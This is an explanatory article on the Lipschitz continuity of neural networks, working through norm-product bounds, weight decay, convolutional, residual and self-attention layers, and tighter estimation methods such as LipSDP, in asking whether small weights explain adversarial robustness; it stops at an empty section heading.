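# Lipschitz continuity of neural networks, and whether it explains the robustness attributed to weight regularisation

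## What is a Lipschitz network, and why might small weights make it robust?

Lipschitz continuity is a limit on how quickly a function can change. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where the double bars stand for length. If the input moves by some distance, the output moves by at most L times that distance. The smallest L that works is the function's Lipschitz constant. The function 3x has constant 3, since its output always moves exactly three times as far as its input. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because it gets steeper without end as x grows. On the interval from −1 to 1, however, its slope never exceeds 2 in size, so there it has constant 2.

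The condition is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903). *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the inequality to his 1864 study of Fourier series; it later became a textbook condition for a differential equation to have exactly one solution. Machine learning researchers took it up after they found, in the early 2010s, that changes too small for a person to see could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. A small Lipschitz constant would limit how much such changes can alter a network's output. A network's weights set an upper limit on its constant, and weight decay, a common training technique, keeps weights small, so it might make networks harder to fool.

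### Networks, scores and distances

A feedforward ReLU network alternates two operations. A layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. Then the ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative entry with zero and leaves the rest alone. With two layers of weights the whole network is

f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

and deeper networks repeat the pattern. The convolutional layers common in image classifiers fit the same description, because a convolution is also multiplication by a matrix, only a very large one with many repeated entries.

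The last layer produces one score, or logit, per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is right. Brau and colleagues point out that the label cannot be a Lipschitz function of the image, because it jumps from one class to another at the decision boundary and Lipschitz functions do not jump. The term "Lipschitz classifier" therefore refers to a classifier whose scores are Lipschitz.

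The two most important measures of distance here are the ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ norms. The ℓ₂ norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. MNIST, for example, is a standard test set of grey images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If every pixel in an image changes by 0.1, the change has ℓ∞ norm 0.1 but ℓ₂ norm 2.8. If a single pixel changes by 1, both norms are 1. The first change is therefore larger in ℓ₂, and the second is larger in ℓ∞. The Lipschitz constant also depends on the choice of norms, so it means little unless they are stated. A function that adds up the 784 pixels has constant 28 if ℓ₂ measures the input, and 784 if ℓ∞ does.

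The Lipschitz constant is related to the network's slopes through the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each input coordinate. For a function with a single output, the Jacobian is the gradient, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard result that the ℓ₂ Lipschitz constant is the greatest length the gradient reaches anywhere. With several outputs, the gradient's length is replaced by the Jacobian's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector in Euclidean length, and also its largest singular value. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as the same units stay switched on, the network multiplies the input by a fixed matrix, which is its Jacobian, and adds a constant. A different matrix applies once the set of switched-on units changes.

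The constant over the whole input space is the global Lipschitz constant. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, define a local constant by the same formula with both inputs confined to a bounded region, typically a small ball around one image. A toy network with two hidden units shows the difference:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 9 · max(0, x − 10)

The function's slope is 0 for negative x, 1 for x between 0 and 10, and 10 for x above 10. The global constant is therefore 10, while the local constant on the interval from 3 to 7 is 1. A local constant can never exceed the global one.

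Every ReLU network of this kind has a finite global Lipschitz constant, but some modern architectures do not. Dot-product self-attention, the core of the transformers behind large language models, has no such constant over unrestricted inputs, because the bound grows with the size of the input. Luo and colleagues note that it is still Lipschitz when inputs are restricted to a ball of fixed size.

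### Adversarial examples and how to measure robustness

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Random noise is far less harmful. In one comparison on MNIST, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable.

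An adversarial example is now usually defined formally as an input x + δ that the classifier gets wrong even though the change δ has norm at most ε. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) states this definition for the ℓ₂ norm. The number ε, the attacker's budget, must be small enough that the right answer stays the same for a human observer.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes can have an effect in the simplest case, a linear score wᵀx with n inputs. An attacker who may change each input by ε raises those with positive weights and lowers those with negative ones. If the weights have average magnitude m, the score moves by ε · m · n. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is still only ε, but the effect adds up over all n inputs, and an image has many. The paper uses this result to derive the fast gradient sign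 method, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss (the quantity that training aims to minimise, large when the network is wrong). On MNIST, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, this single step raised the error of a linear softmax classifier to 99.9%. The simplest argument for small weights follows from the same formula, because the score moves in proportion to m.

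Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and continues to get right under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of realistic size, because the problem is NP-hard, so researchers approach it from two sides:

- An attack searches for a bad change. If it fails, there may still be one that it missed, so the accuracy that remains under attack is an upper bound on the true figure.
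- A certificate is a proof that no change of size ε alters a prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which it has such a proof. Some inputs may be safe without anyone being able to prove it, so this is a lower bound.

Suppose an attack fails on 60 of 100 test images and a proof certifies 40 as robust. The true robust accuracy is then between 40% and 60%. Published "robust accuracy" is nearly always the upper figure, which a weak attack inflates. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a common evaluation to address this, using an ensemble of attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes *RobustBench* as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. A Lipschitz constant helps certify the lower figure. If the scores cannot change enough within the attack budget to use up the margin, the prediction cannot change.

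The main practical defence does without Lipschitz constants. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, replaces the ordinary training problem with a nested one:

minimise over the weights θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the worst change to each training image x with label y, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the network still does well on the changed image. They searched with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient-sign steps and projects the result back into the permitted ball after each one. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against the strongest ℓ∞ attacks they tried. The search for the worst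 change is only approximate, so adversarial training alone yields no certificate.

### Weight decay in its two forms

Weight decay comes in two versions that share a name. The first is a penalty, L2 regularisation. Put all the weights of the network into one long vector θ and add a term to the loss:

loss(θ) + (λ′/2) · ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ′ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single weight matrix, the square root of the sum of squared entries is its Frobenius norm, so the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the layers (leaving biases aside). The Frobenius norm and the spectral norm are different quantities. A 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has Frobenius norm 5 and spectral norm 4.

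The second version is a shrinking step. At every update, training multiplies the weights by a number slightly below one and then makes the usual gradient move:

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α∇loss(θ)

Here α is the learning rate, the length of the steps. For plain gradient descent, including the stochastic kind (SGD) that uses a small batch of data at a time, the two versions are the same thing. The gradient of the penalty is λ′θ, so a step on the penalised loss gives

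θ − α∇loss(θ) − αλ′θ = (1 − αλ′)θ − α∇loss(θ)

which is the shrinking step with λ = αλ′. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ′ = 0.0005, for instance, each step shrinks every weight by 0.005%.

The equivalence fails for Adam, a popular optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the pull towards zero by the same number, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink proportionally less, whereas the separate shrinking step shrinks all weights by the same proportion. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no choice of λ′ reproduces the shrinking step for optimisers that rescale gradients unevenly in this way, and they proposed AdamW, a variant of Adam that keeps the step separate. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025)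 identifies SGD with momentum, which moves along a running average of past gradients, as another exception. Software libraries have often called the penalty "weight decay", so two networks reported as trained with weight decay may have been regularised differently.

### The argument from small weights to robustness

With these terms in place, the case for weight decay as a source of robustness has four steps:

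1. Weight decay shrinks the norms of the network's weight matrices.
2. Smaller norms mean a smaller global Lipschitz constant, since the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on it.
3. A smaller global constant means smaller local constants around real inputs.
4. Small local constants keep the scores from moving far when an attacker changes the input, so the prediction does not flip.

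Liang and Huang stated steps 2 to 4 in the opposite direction, from large norms to lost robustness, to dispute them. They said this reasoning came from a widespread belief in the field, and they counted weight decay among the methods that regularise norms.

The belief goes back to the paper that named adversarial examples, in which Szegedy and colleagues treated the network as a chain of layers and asked how much each could magnify a change. ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch) never increase the distance between two inputs, so any magnification in those layers has to come from the weights, and the spectral norm measures it. They computed this norm for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The values were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Their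 product is about 793,000, not counting the network's normalisation layers. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that a large bound on magnification does not show that adversarial examples exist, but a small one would guarantee that there are none. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, which is close to weight decay but targets the spectral norm instead of the sum of squared weights. They hoped this would lower the generalisation error, that is, lead to fewer mistakes on new data.

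They ran no experiment on the proposal. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, took it up four years later and made the link to robustness explicit with a short inequality:

adversarial loss ≤ ordinary loss + λₗ · Λ · ε

The adversarial loss is the average loss under the worst change of size ε, Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the network, and λₗ is that of the loss function, which is at most √2 for the usual log-loss in the ℓ₂ norm. For a network with Λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, an attacker can therefore raise the average loss by at most about 0.14. Their method keeps the constant of every hidden layer at or below 1, so the product of these constants cannot grow with depth. They argued that ordinary weight decay on the last layer is then enough to control the constant of the whole network. The four-step argument instead relies on weight decay to control the constant of every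 layer.

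## How do weight norms bound the Lipschitz constant?

Step 2 of the argument, that small weight norms imply a small global Lipschitz constant, rests on two short calculations. The first derives the product bound layer by layer, and the second connects that bound to the L2 penalty.

### One layer at a time

A linear layer turns x into Wx + b. For two inputs x and x′ the outputs differ by

(Wx + b) − (Wx′ + b) = W(x − x′)

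so the bias cancels, and the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. For Euclidean length this is the spectral norm, ‖W‖₂. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, derive the constant for other norms in the same way. In ℓ∞ it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W.

Computing row sums takes one pass through the weights, but computing the spectral norm takes more work. The usual method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a random vector by W and then by its transpose until the vector points in the direction that W stretches most. Gouk and colleagues note that stopping early underestimates the norm. A product of such estimates is therefore not strictly guaranteed to be an upper bound.

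The ReLU never increases distances, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Luo and colleagues list the constants of other activation functions: 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that is common in transformers.

It remains to combine the layers. If h has constant Lip(h) and g has constant Lip(g), then applying first h and then g gives

‖g(h(x)) − g(h(x′))‖ ≤ Lip(g) · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(h) · ‖x − x′‖

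so constants multiply. For a ReLU network f with d layers of weights, the activations contribute only factors of 1, and the result is

Lip(f) ≤ ‖W_d‖₂ · … · ‖W₂‖₂ · ‖W₁‖₂

This is the norm-product bound. *How Smooth Is Attention?* credits it to Szegedy and colleagues, who used it for their AlexNet figures. Kuang, Xu and colleagues call it the "trivial bound" in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* (2026).

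A network with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases is small enough to check by hand. Let W₁ have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let W₂ be the single row (1, −1). Then

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

When both hidden units are on, f(x) = 2x₂, and the gradient (0, 2) has length 2. When only one is on, the gradient is (1, 1) or (−1, 1), with length 1.41. The true ℓ₂ constant is therefore 2. W₁ and W₂ each have spectral norm √2, and the bound is the product of these norms, which is also 2. The bound is exact here, but in trained networks it is usually far above the true constant.

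The choice of norm matters even here. In ℓ∞ the largest row sum is 2 for each matrix, so the product is 4, although the true ℓ∞ constant is 2. An ℓ₂ bound can also be used for ℓ∞ attacks, but for n inputs it must be multiplied by √n (28 for MNIST), because a change can be up to √n times larger in ℓ₂ than in ℓ∞.

### From squared weights to the bound

Two inequalities relate the spectral norms to the squared weights that weight decay penalises. The first is that a matrix's spectral norm is never larger than its Frobenius norm. A matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions by factors called its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The spectral norm is σ₁, and the squared Frobenius norm is σ₁² + σ₂² + …, which is at least σ₁².

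The second is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, by which the product of d non-negative numbers is at most their average raised to the power d. Take the squared Frobenius norms of the d layers as the numbers, and let S be their sum, which is the sum of all squared weights in the network. Their product is then at most (S/d)^d. Taking the square root and putting everything together gives

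Lip(f) ≤ product of spectral norms ≤ product of Frobenius norms ≤ (S/d)^(d/2)

In the small network above, the squared weights add up to 4 in the first layer and 2 in the second, so S = 6 and the four quantities are:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| True Lipschitz constant | 2 |
| Product of spectral norms | 2 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 2.83 |
| Bound from the penalty, (S/2)^(2/2) | 3 |

Leaving biases aside, the L2 penalty is S multiplied by λ′/2, so a network whose penalty is small enough must have a small Lipschitz constant. The last bound becomes more sensitive to S as the network gets deeper. Halving S halves the bound for a network with two layers and divides it by 16 for one with eight.

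For wide networks, however, replacing spectral norms with Frobenius norms makes the bound much looser. A common initialisation for a ReLU layer with n inputs and n outputs draws each weight at random with variance 2/n. For n = 512, the spectral norm is then about 2.8 and the Frobenius norm about 32. Over eight such layers, the product of Frobenius norms is roughly 270 million times the product of spectral norms. The two norms are equal only if the matrix has a single non-zero singular value.

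The step that uses the average is exact when all layers have the same Frobenius norm. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can always make these norms equal without changing the function. Because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z) for any positive c, multiplying one layer's weights and bias by c and dividing the next layer's weights by c leaves every output unchanged. This also preserves the product of spectral norms, but it can change S. In the example, dividing W₁ by 1.19 and multiplying W₂ by 1.19 reduces S from 6 to 5.66 and the penalty-based bound from 3 to 2.83. An L2 penalty can therefore act partly by evening out the layers' norms, which does not change the network's sensitivity.

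### Lowering the penalty without lowering the constant

The chain of inequalities gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. A smaller S lowers this bound, but the constant itself may still rise. In the two-layer network f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x), weights of 3 and 0.5 give an S of 9.25 and a Lipschitz constant of 1.5. Changing the weights to 2 and 2 lowers S to 8 but raises the constant to 4.

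The same can happen inside one matrix, because the penalty depends on every singular value and the norm-product bound only on the largest. In the earlier diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4, reducing the 3 to zero would cut the penalty from 25 to 16, or by 36%, but leave the spectral norm at 4. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) explains that weight decay multiplies all singular values by the same number, whereas spectral weight decay shrinks only the largest. Ordinary weight decay therefore also weakens directions that don't affect the bound, some of which the classifier may need.

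The shrinking step alone lowers the bound, because it multiplies every layer's spectral norm by 1 − λ and therefore multiplies their product by (1 − λ)^d. With eight layers and the 0.005% shrinkage per step from the earlier example, the product falls by about 0.04% at each step. But the gradient step that follows can raise the product again, and in general nobody can predict where the two steps will balance.

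One exception is Muon, a recent optimiser that reshapes each update so that all its singular values are about equal and its spectral norm is at most the learning rate α. Suppose each training step multiplies a weight matrix by 1 − αλ′ and then adds such an update. If the matrix has spectral norm 1/λ′ before the step, its norm afterwards is at most

(1 − αλ′) / λ′ + α = 1/λ′

so a matrix that starts below 1/λ′ can never exceed it. Newhouse and colleagues credit this observation to Pethick and colleagues (2025). They add that AdamW offers no comparable guarantee, because nothing controls the spectral norm of its updates. Even the guaranteed cap can be generous. With λ′ = 0.1 it is 10 per layer, which allows a norm product of 100 million for a network with eight layers.

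### Biases

The biases cancelled in the first line of the derivation, so they appear nowhere in the bound. They do affect the true constant, because they determine which units can be on at the same time. Take

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, b − x)

where the bias b belongs to the second hidden unit. If b = 1, both units are on between 0 and 1, and the slope there is 2. If b = −1, the units are never on together, and the slope is never more than 1. The weights are identical in the two cases and the norm product is 2 in both. Kuang and colleagues point out that any bound which leaves out the biases has to allow for their worst possible values. They construct ReLU layers for which this inflates the bound by a factor proportional to the number of hidden units. Some implementations of weight decay shrink the biases along with the weights, but this has no direct effect on the norm product.

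### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, the kernel, across the image. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of the large matrix that represents the whole operation. Writing this matrix out would take too much memory, but power iteration can estimate the norm without it. Gouk and colleagues apply the convolution and then its transpose, which gives the same result as multiplying by the matrix and then by its transpose.

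As a shortcut, some earlier methods computed the spectral norm of the kernel itself, rearranged into a small matrix with one row per output channel, which differs from the spectral norm of the layer. Suppose the kernel is (1, 1), so that each output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, and the signal wraps around at its ends. If every input is 1, every output is 2, so the layer doubles the signal's Euclidean norm and has constant 2. The rearranged kernel is a single row (1, 1), with spectral norm √2, or about 1.41. This is smaller than the true norm, although Gouk and colleagues call the rearranged norm a loose upper bound. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of positions in the kernel does give an upper bound, because each input can appear in that many overlapping patches. The factor is √2 in this example, which gives exactly 2, and 3 for the common 3 × 3 kernel.

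The same factor matters when relating weight decay to the Lipschitz constant, because the penalty counts each kernel weight once, however often the layer uses it. In the example, the squared weights add up to 2, and their square root, 1.41, is smaller than the layer's true constant. The bound (S/d)^(d/2) therefore fails for convolutional networks unless it is multiplied by the extra factor for each convolutional layer. Ten layers with 3 × 3 kernels multiply the bound by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so weight decay still lowers the bound, but from a much higher initial value.

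### Residual connections

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add their input x to the output h(x) of a branch of ordinary layers. The Lipschitz constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants, and the identity has constant 1, so a residual block x + h(x) has constant at most 1 + Lip(h). Gouk et al. and Luo et al. both give this bound.

The 1 that the skip connection adds to each block's bound makes a large difference in a deep network. Newhouse and colleagues use the example of a branch that copies its input. The branch has constant 1, so each block doubles its input, and 50 blocks multiply it by about 10¹⁵. Small weights in the branches help a good deal. If every branch has constant 0.1, the bound for 50 blocks is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. But as the weights shrink, the bound for the blocks never falls below 1, whereas the bound for a plain chain of layers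 would go to zero.

Luo and colleagues extend the calculation to networks with arbitrary skip connections. Their bound multiplies the constants along each path from input to output and adds up the products. A chain of N residual blocks has 2^N paths, since a signal can go through the branch or around it at every block. Normalisation layers, which most residual networks also contain, introduce further factors that the weight matrices do not determine.

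### Self-attention

Dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved this for every p-norm, including ℓ∞, in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. A self-attention layer takes a sequence of vectors, one per token (a piece of text or a patch of an image), and replaces each with a weighted average over the whole sequence. The weights depend on dot products between the vectors.

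Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The output for token i is an average of all n tokens, in which token j has a weight proportional to exp(a · xᵢ · xⱼ). The number a comes from the layer's trained weights. If xᵢ = 0, all the weights in the average are equal, and the output for token i changes with xᵢ at the rate

1/n + a · Var(x₁, …, xₙ)

where Var is the variance of the tokens. Take a = 1 and the three tokens 0, t and −t. The rate is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. The further apart the other tokens are, the faster a small change in the first one tips the average towards one of them. The trained weights are the same throughout, so no formula that contains only weight norms can bound this layer, and weight decay cannot give it a global constant, short of setting a to zero.

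One way out is to bound the inputs. Luo and colleagues reproduce a bound from *How Smooth Is Attention?* for a layer with one set of attention weights, when every input vector has length at most R:

√3 · ‖W_V‖₂ · √(‖A‖₂² · R⁴ · (4n + 1) + n)

Here W_V is the matrix applied to the tokens before averaging, and A combines the two matrices that produce the dot products. The bound again depends on the weight norms, but it also grows with the square root of the sequence length and roughly with the square of R. If both norms are 1 and there are 100 tokens, the bound is about 39 for R = 1 and about 3,470 for R = 10.

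*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats the restriction to bounded inputs as minor, since a real model has only finitely many possible inputs. This makes the constant finite, but it may still be large. Kim and colleagues also raise a difficulty with deeper models, where the inputs to later attention layers lie in a region that depends on the weights of the earlier ones. Many transformers apply layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, just before attention. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) uses this to keep the inputs of every attention layer within a fixed region, which gives a finite constant for each layer in terms of its weight norms.

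Kim and colleagues instead changed the layer, replacing the dot product with the squared distance between tokens and using the same matrix for both sides of the comparison. The resulting layer has a global ℓ₂ Lipschitz constant, with a bound that grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length. In four-layer models trained to predict the next character of English text, the change raised the test loss only slightly, from 1.032 to 1.040. Dividing each attention layer by its bound, which brings its constant below 1, raised the loss to 1.135.

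Newhouse and colleagues kept the dot product but scaled it down more strongly, removed layer normalisation and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average. They also capped the norm of every weight matrix during training. Together these changes give the whole transformer a finite bound computable from its weights. The bound was 10²⁶⁴ for a language model with 145 million parameters that matched the accuracy of an ordinary one.

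## How close is the weight-norm bound to the true constant?

The norm-product bound can exceed the true constant even in a network with only two hidden units. The absolute value function is such a network:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, whose slope is −1 or 1 everywhere except at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Each of its two weight matrices has spectral norm √2, so the weight-norm bound, which is the product of the two norms, is 2. The first layer turns x into (x, −x), which is √2 times as long as x. The ReLU then sets the negative entry to zero, which brings the vector back to the length of x. The second layer adds the two entries, which does not lengthen a vector with only one non-zero entry.

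Step 2 of the argument still holds despite such examples, because a small enough bound guarantees a small constant. But the step is much weaker if the bound is typically a thousand times too high, because weight decay could then lower the bound a hundredfold without lowering the constant.

### Where the slack comes from

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, a revision of the paper that called the bound "trivial", describe several causes. One is dead neurons, which are units that stay off for every input. Take

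f(x) = max(0, −1000 · max(0, 1000x))

The inner unit never produces a negative value, so the outer unit always receives zero or less and outputs zero. The true constant is therefore 0, but the bound is one million. The paper also contains a unit that is extremely steep, but only while a value from the previous layer lies in a certain interval. Whether the value ever falls in that interval depends on what the earlier layers can produce, and the norms of the weight matrices do not contain this information.

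Biases, which the norm product ignores, also contribute to the gap, and their effect can grow with the width of a layer. For example, a network with a single input might add up d hidden units with weights that alternate between −1 and 1. If every bias is 1, the units cancel and the output is constant. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, half the units switch on before the other half, and between those two points the slope has magnitude d/2. With 100 hidden units, the bound is 100 in both cases, while the true constant is 0 in the first and 50 in the second.

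A third cause is ill-conditioned weights, meaning matrices that stretch some directions far more than others. Suppose one linear layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the constant is 1, but each has spectral norm 10, so the bound is 100. Kuang and colleagues prove that when the product of square linear layers is the identity, the bound is exact only if each layer stretches all directions equally.

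Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimate how much this kind of mismatch could matter in a network with activations. The norm product is exact only if the vector that one layer stretches most leaves the activation in the direction that the next layer stretches most. A ReLU can only keep or delete entries, which limits how well it can align the two directions. If the directions are random, the layers are wide and each layer's largest singular value is much larger than the rest, even the most favourable pattern of active units gives a stretch smaller than the norm product by a factor of π for each activation layer. A network with five weight layers has four activation layers, so the bound is at least π⁴, or about 97, times too high. Trained layers are not random and their other singular values are not negligible, so this calculation only suggests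 how the overestimate can grow with depth.

### Rescaling single units

Rescaling a whole layer and undoing it in the next leaves the product of spectral norms unchanged. Rescaling a single hidden unit generally does not. Dividing the unit's incoming weights and bias by c and multiplying its outgoing weights by c still preserves the function. The network

f(x₁, x₂) = (3 · max(0, x₁), 3 · max(0, x₂))

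has two hidden units, one for each coordinate, and a Lipschitz constant of 3. These are three ways to write it:

| Incoming weights of units 1 and 2 | Outgoing weights | Norm product | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 and 1.73 | 1.73 and 1.73 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 9 | 20 |
| 0.03 and 1 | 100 and 3 | 100 | 10,010 |

The bound grows without limit as c becomes more extreme. Kuang and colleagues state as a theorem that any ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large bound.

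The last column shows why an L2 penalty works against this type of slack. Let p be the sum of a unit's squared incoming weights and q the sum of its squared outgoing weights. After rescaling, they contribute p/c² + c²q to the penalty, which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Since rescaling does not change the ordinary loss, a network that minimises the penalised loss must have p = q at every hidden unit (with p including the squared bias if the penalty covers biases). The first row of the table shows this case, and the bound there is exact.

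Weight decay also removes some of the slack from dead neurons. If a unit is off for all training inputs, the loss gradient with respect to its weights is zero, so weight decay shrinks them unopposed. At 0.005% per step, the weights halve about every 14,000 steps. Other slack remains, as in the absolute value network, where each unit already has p = q = 1 but the bound is still twice the constant.

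### Estimating the true constant

Measuring the slack exactly in a trained network requires its true constant, which is hard to compute. The constant is the largest spectral norm among the Jacobians of the network's linear pieces, and a network with 100 hidden units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, pieces. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two layers of weights. They showed that any method for computing it could also maximise a convex quadratic function over a cube, a problem already known to be NP-hard. Exact methods based on mixed-integer programming or branch and bound exist, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so researchers usually bracket the constant between a lower and an upper estimate.

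For any two inputs, the distance between the outputs divided by the distance between the inputs gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The Jacobian's spectral norm at any single point gives another. Each evaluation takes a few passes through the network, so both methods work on any network that can be trained. Getting a tight bound is harder because it requires finding where the network is steepest. Scaman and Virmaux point out that gradient methods have no direction to follow in a ReLU network, because the Jacobian is constant within each linear piece. For smooth networks, Luo and colleagues use Adam to search for the input with the largest gradient.

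Searches of this kind can greatly underestimate the Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks on synthetic data with only two input dimensions, so that a fine grid could cover the whole input space. For a ten-layer network, the grid gave an estimate of 17.1, compared with 10.0 from the data points and 5.8 from simulated annealing, a random search. Images have too many input dimensions for a grid to be practical.

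A tighter upper bound takes more work than multiplying norms. Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, splits each weight matrix between its two neighbouring activation layers. It then takes each activation layer separately, finds the pattern of switched-on units that gives the largest norm, and multiplies the results. Trying every pattern is feasible for layers of up to about 20 units. For larger layers they used a gradient search, which came within 1% of the optimum wherever they could check it.

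The more precise approach is semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the method, called LipSDP. It rests on a simple fact about activations. If the input of a ReLU changes by Δv, its output changes by some Δz between 0 and Δv, which is equivalent to

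Δz · (Δv − Δz) ≥ 0

The norm product uses only the weaker fact that |Δz| ≤ |Δv|, which would also let the output fall as the input rises. In the absolute value network, when x changes by Δx, the inputs of the two units change by Δx and −Δx, and the output changes by Δf = Δz₁ + Δz₂. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

Δx² − Δf² = 2Δz₁(Δx − Δz₁) + 2Δz₂(−Δx − Δz₂) + (Δx − Δz₁ + Δz₂)²

No term on the right can be negative, so |Δf| ≤ |Δx|, which proves a Lipschitz bound of 1. This bound is exact. LipSDP automates the search for such a proof. It assigns each hidden unit a non-negative multiplier (here 2 for both) and finds the smallest L for which L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖², minus the multiplied terms, is never negative.

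LipSDP still leaves some slack because it ignores biases. The function max(0, 3x) − max(0, 2x) has a constant of 1, since both units switch on at zero and their slopes subtract. Its norm product is about 5.1 and LipSDP gives 3, which would be the true constant if biases made the steeper unit switch on first. One early variant, which used a full matrix in place of the separate multipliers, also contained a mistake. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) found counterexamples to it in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, according to *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025).

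### The cost of a tighter bound

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the tightest upper bound with a polynomial-time guarantee, but also as severely limited in scale. In the training method of ul Abdeen and colleagues, the computation for the semidefinite step grows with the cube of the number of activations, so doubling the hidden units multiplies it by eight. The extra precision over the norm product comes from analysing neighbouring layers together. They show that if the layers are instead treated as fully independent to reduce computation, the best bound for each layer is its spectral norm, and the overall bound is again the product of these norms.

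Several later methods keep this coupling but organise the calculation better. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the single large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones, which saves the most time in deep networks. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, treated the layers as successive time steps and used dynamic programming. They extended the approach to convolutional and pooling layers and applied it to networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. But *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) reports that no earlier speed-up worked well for networks that are both deep and wide. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods of this kind as much less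 scalable than the norm product.

Part of the gain can be had with less computation. Kuang and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST and computed three upper bounds for it. The norm product was 26.78. ECLipsE, a layer-by-layer semidefinite method that two of them had published in 2024, lowered this to 17.88 in just under five minutes. Searching for the best rescaling of the hidden units and then taking the ordinary norm product gave 21.94 in 31 seconds. More than half of the improvement therefore came from rescaling, which doesn't change the function the network computes. In networks trained with adaptive optimisers, they found almost no difference between the two methods.

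### Measured gaps

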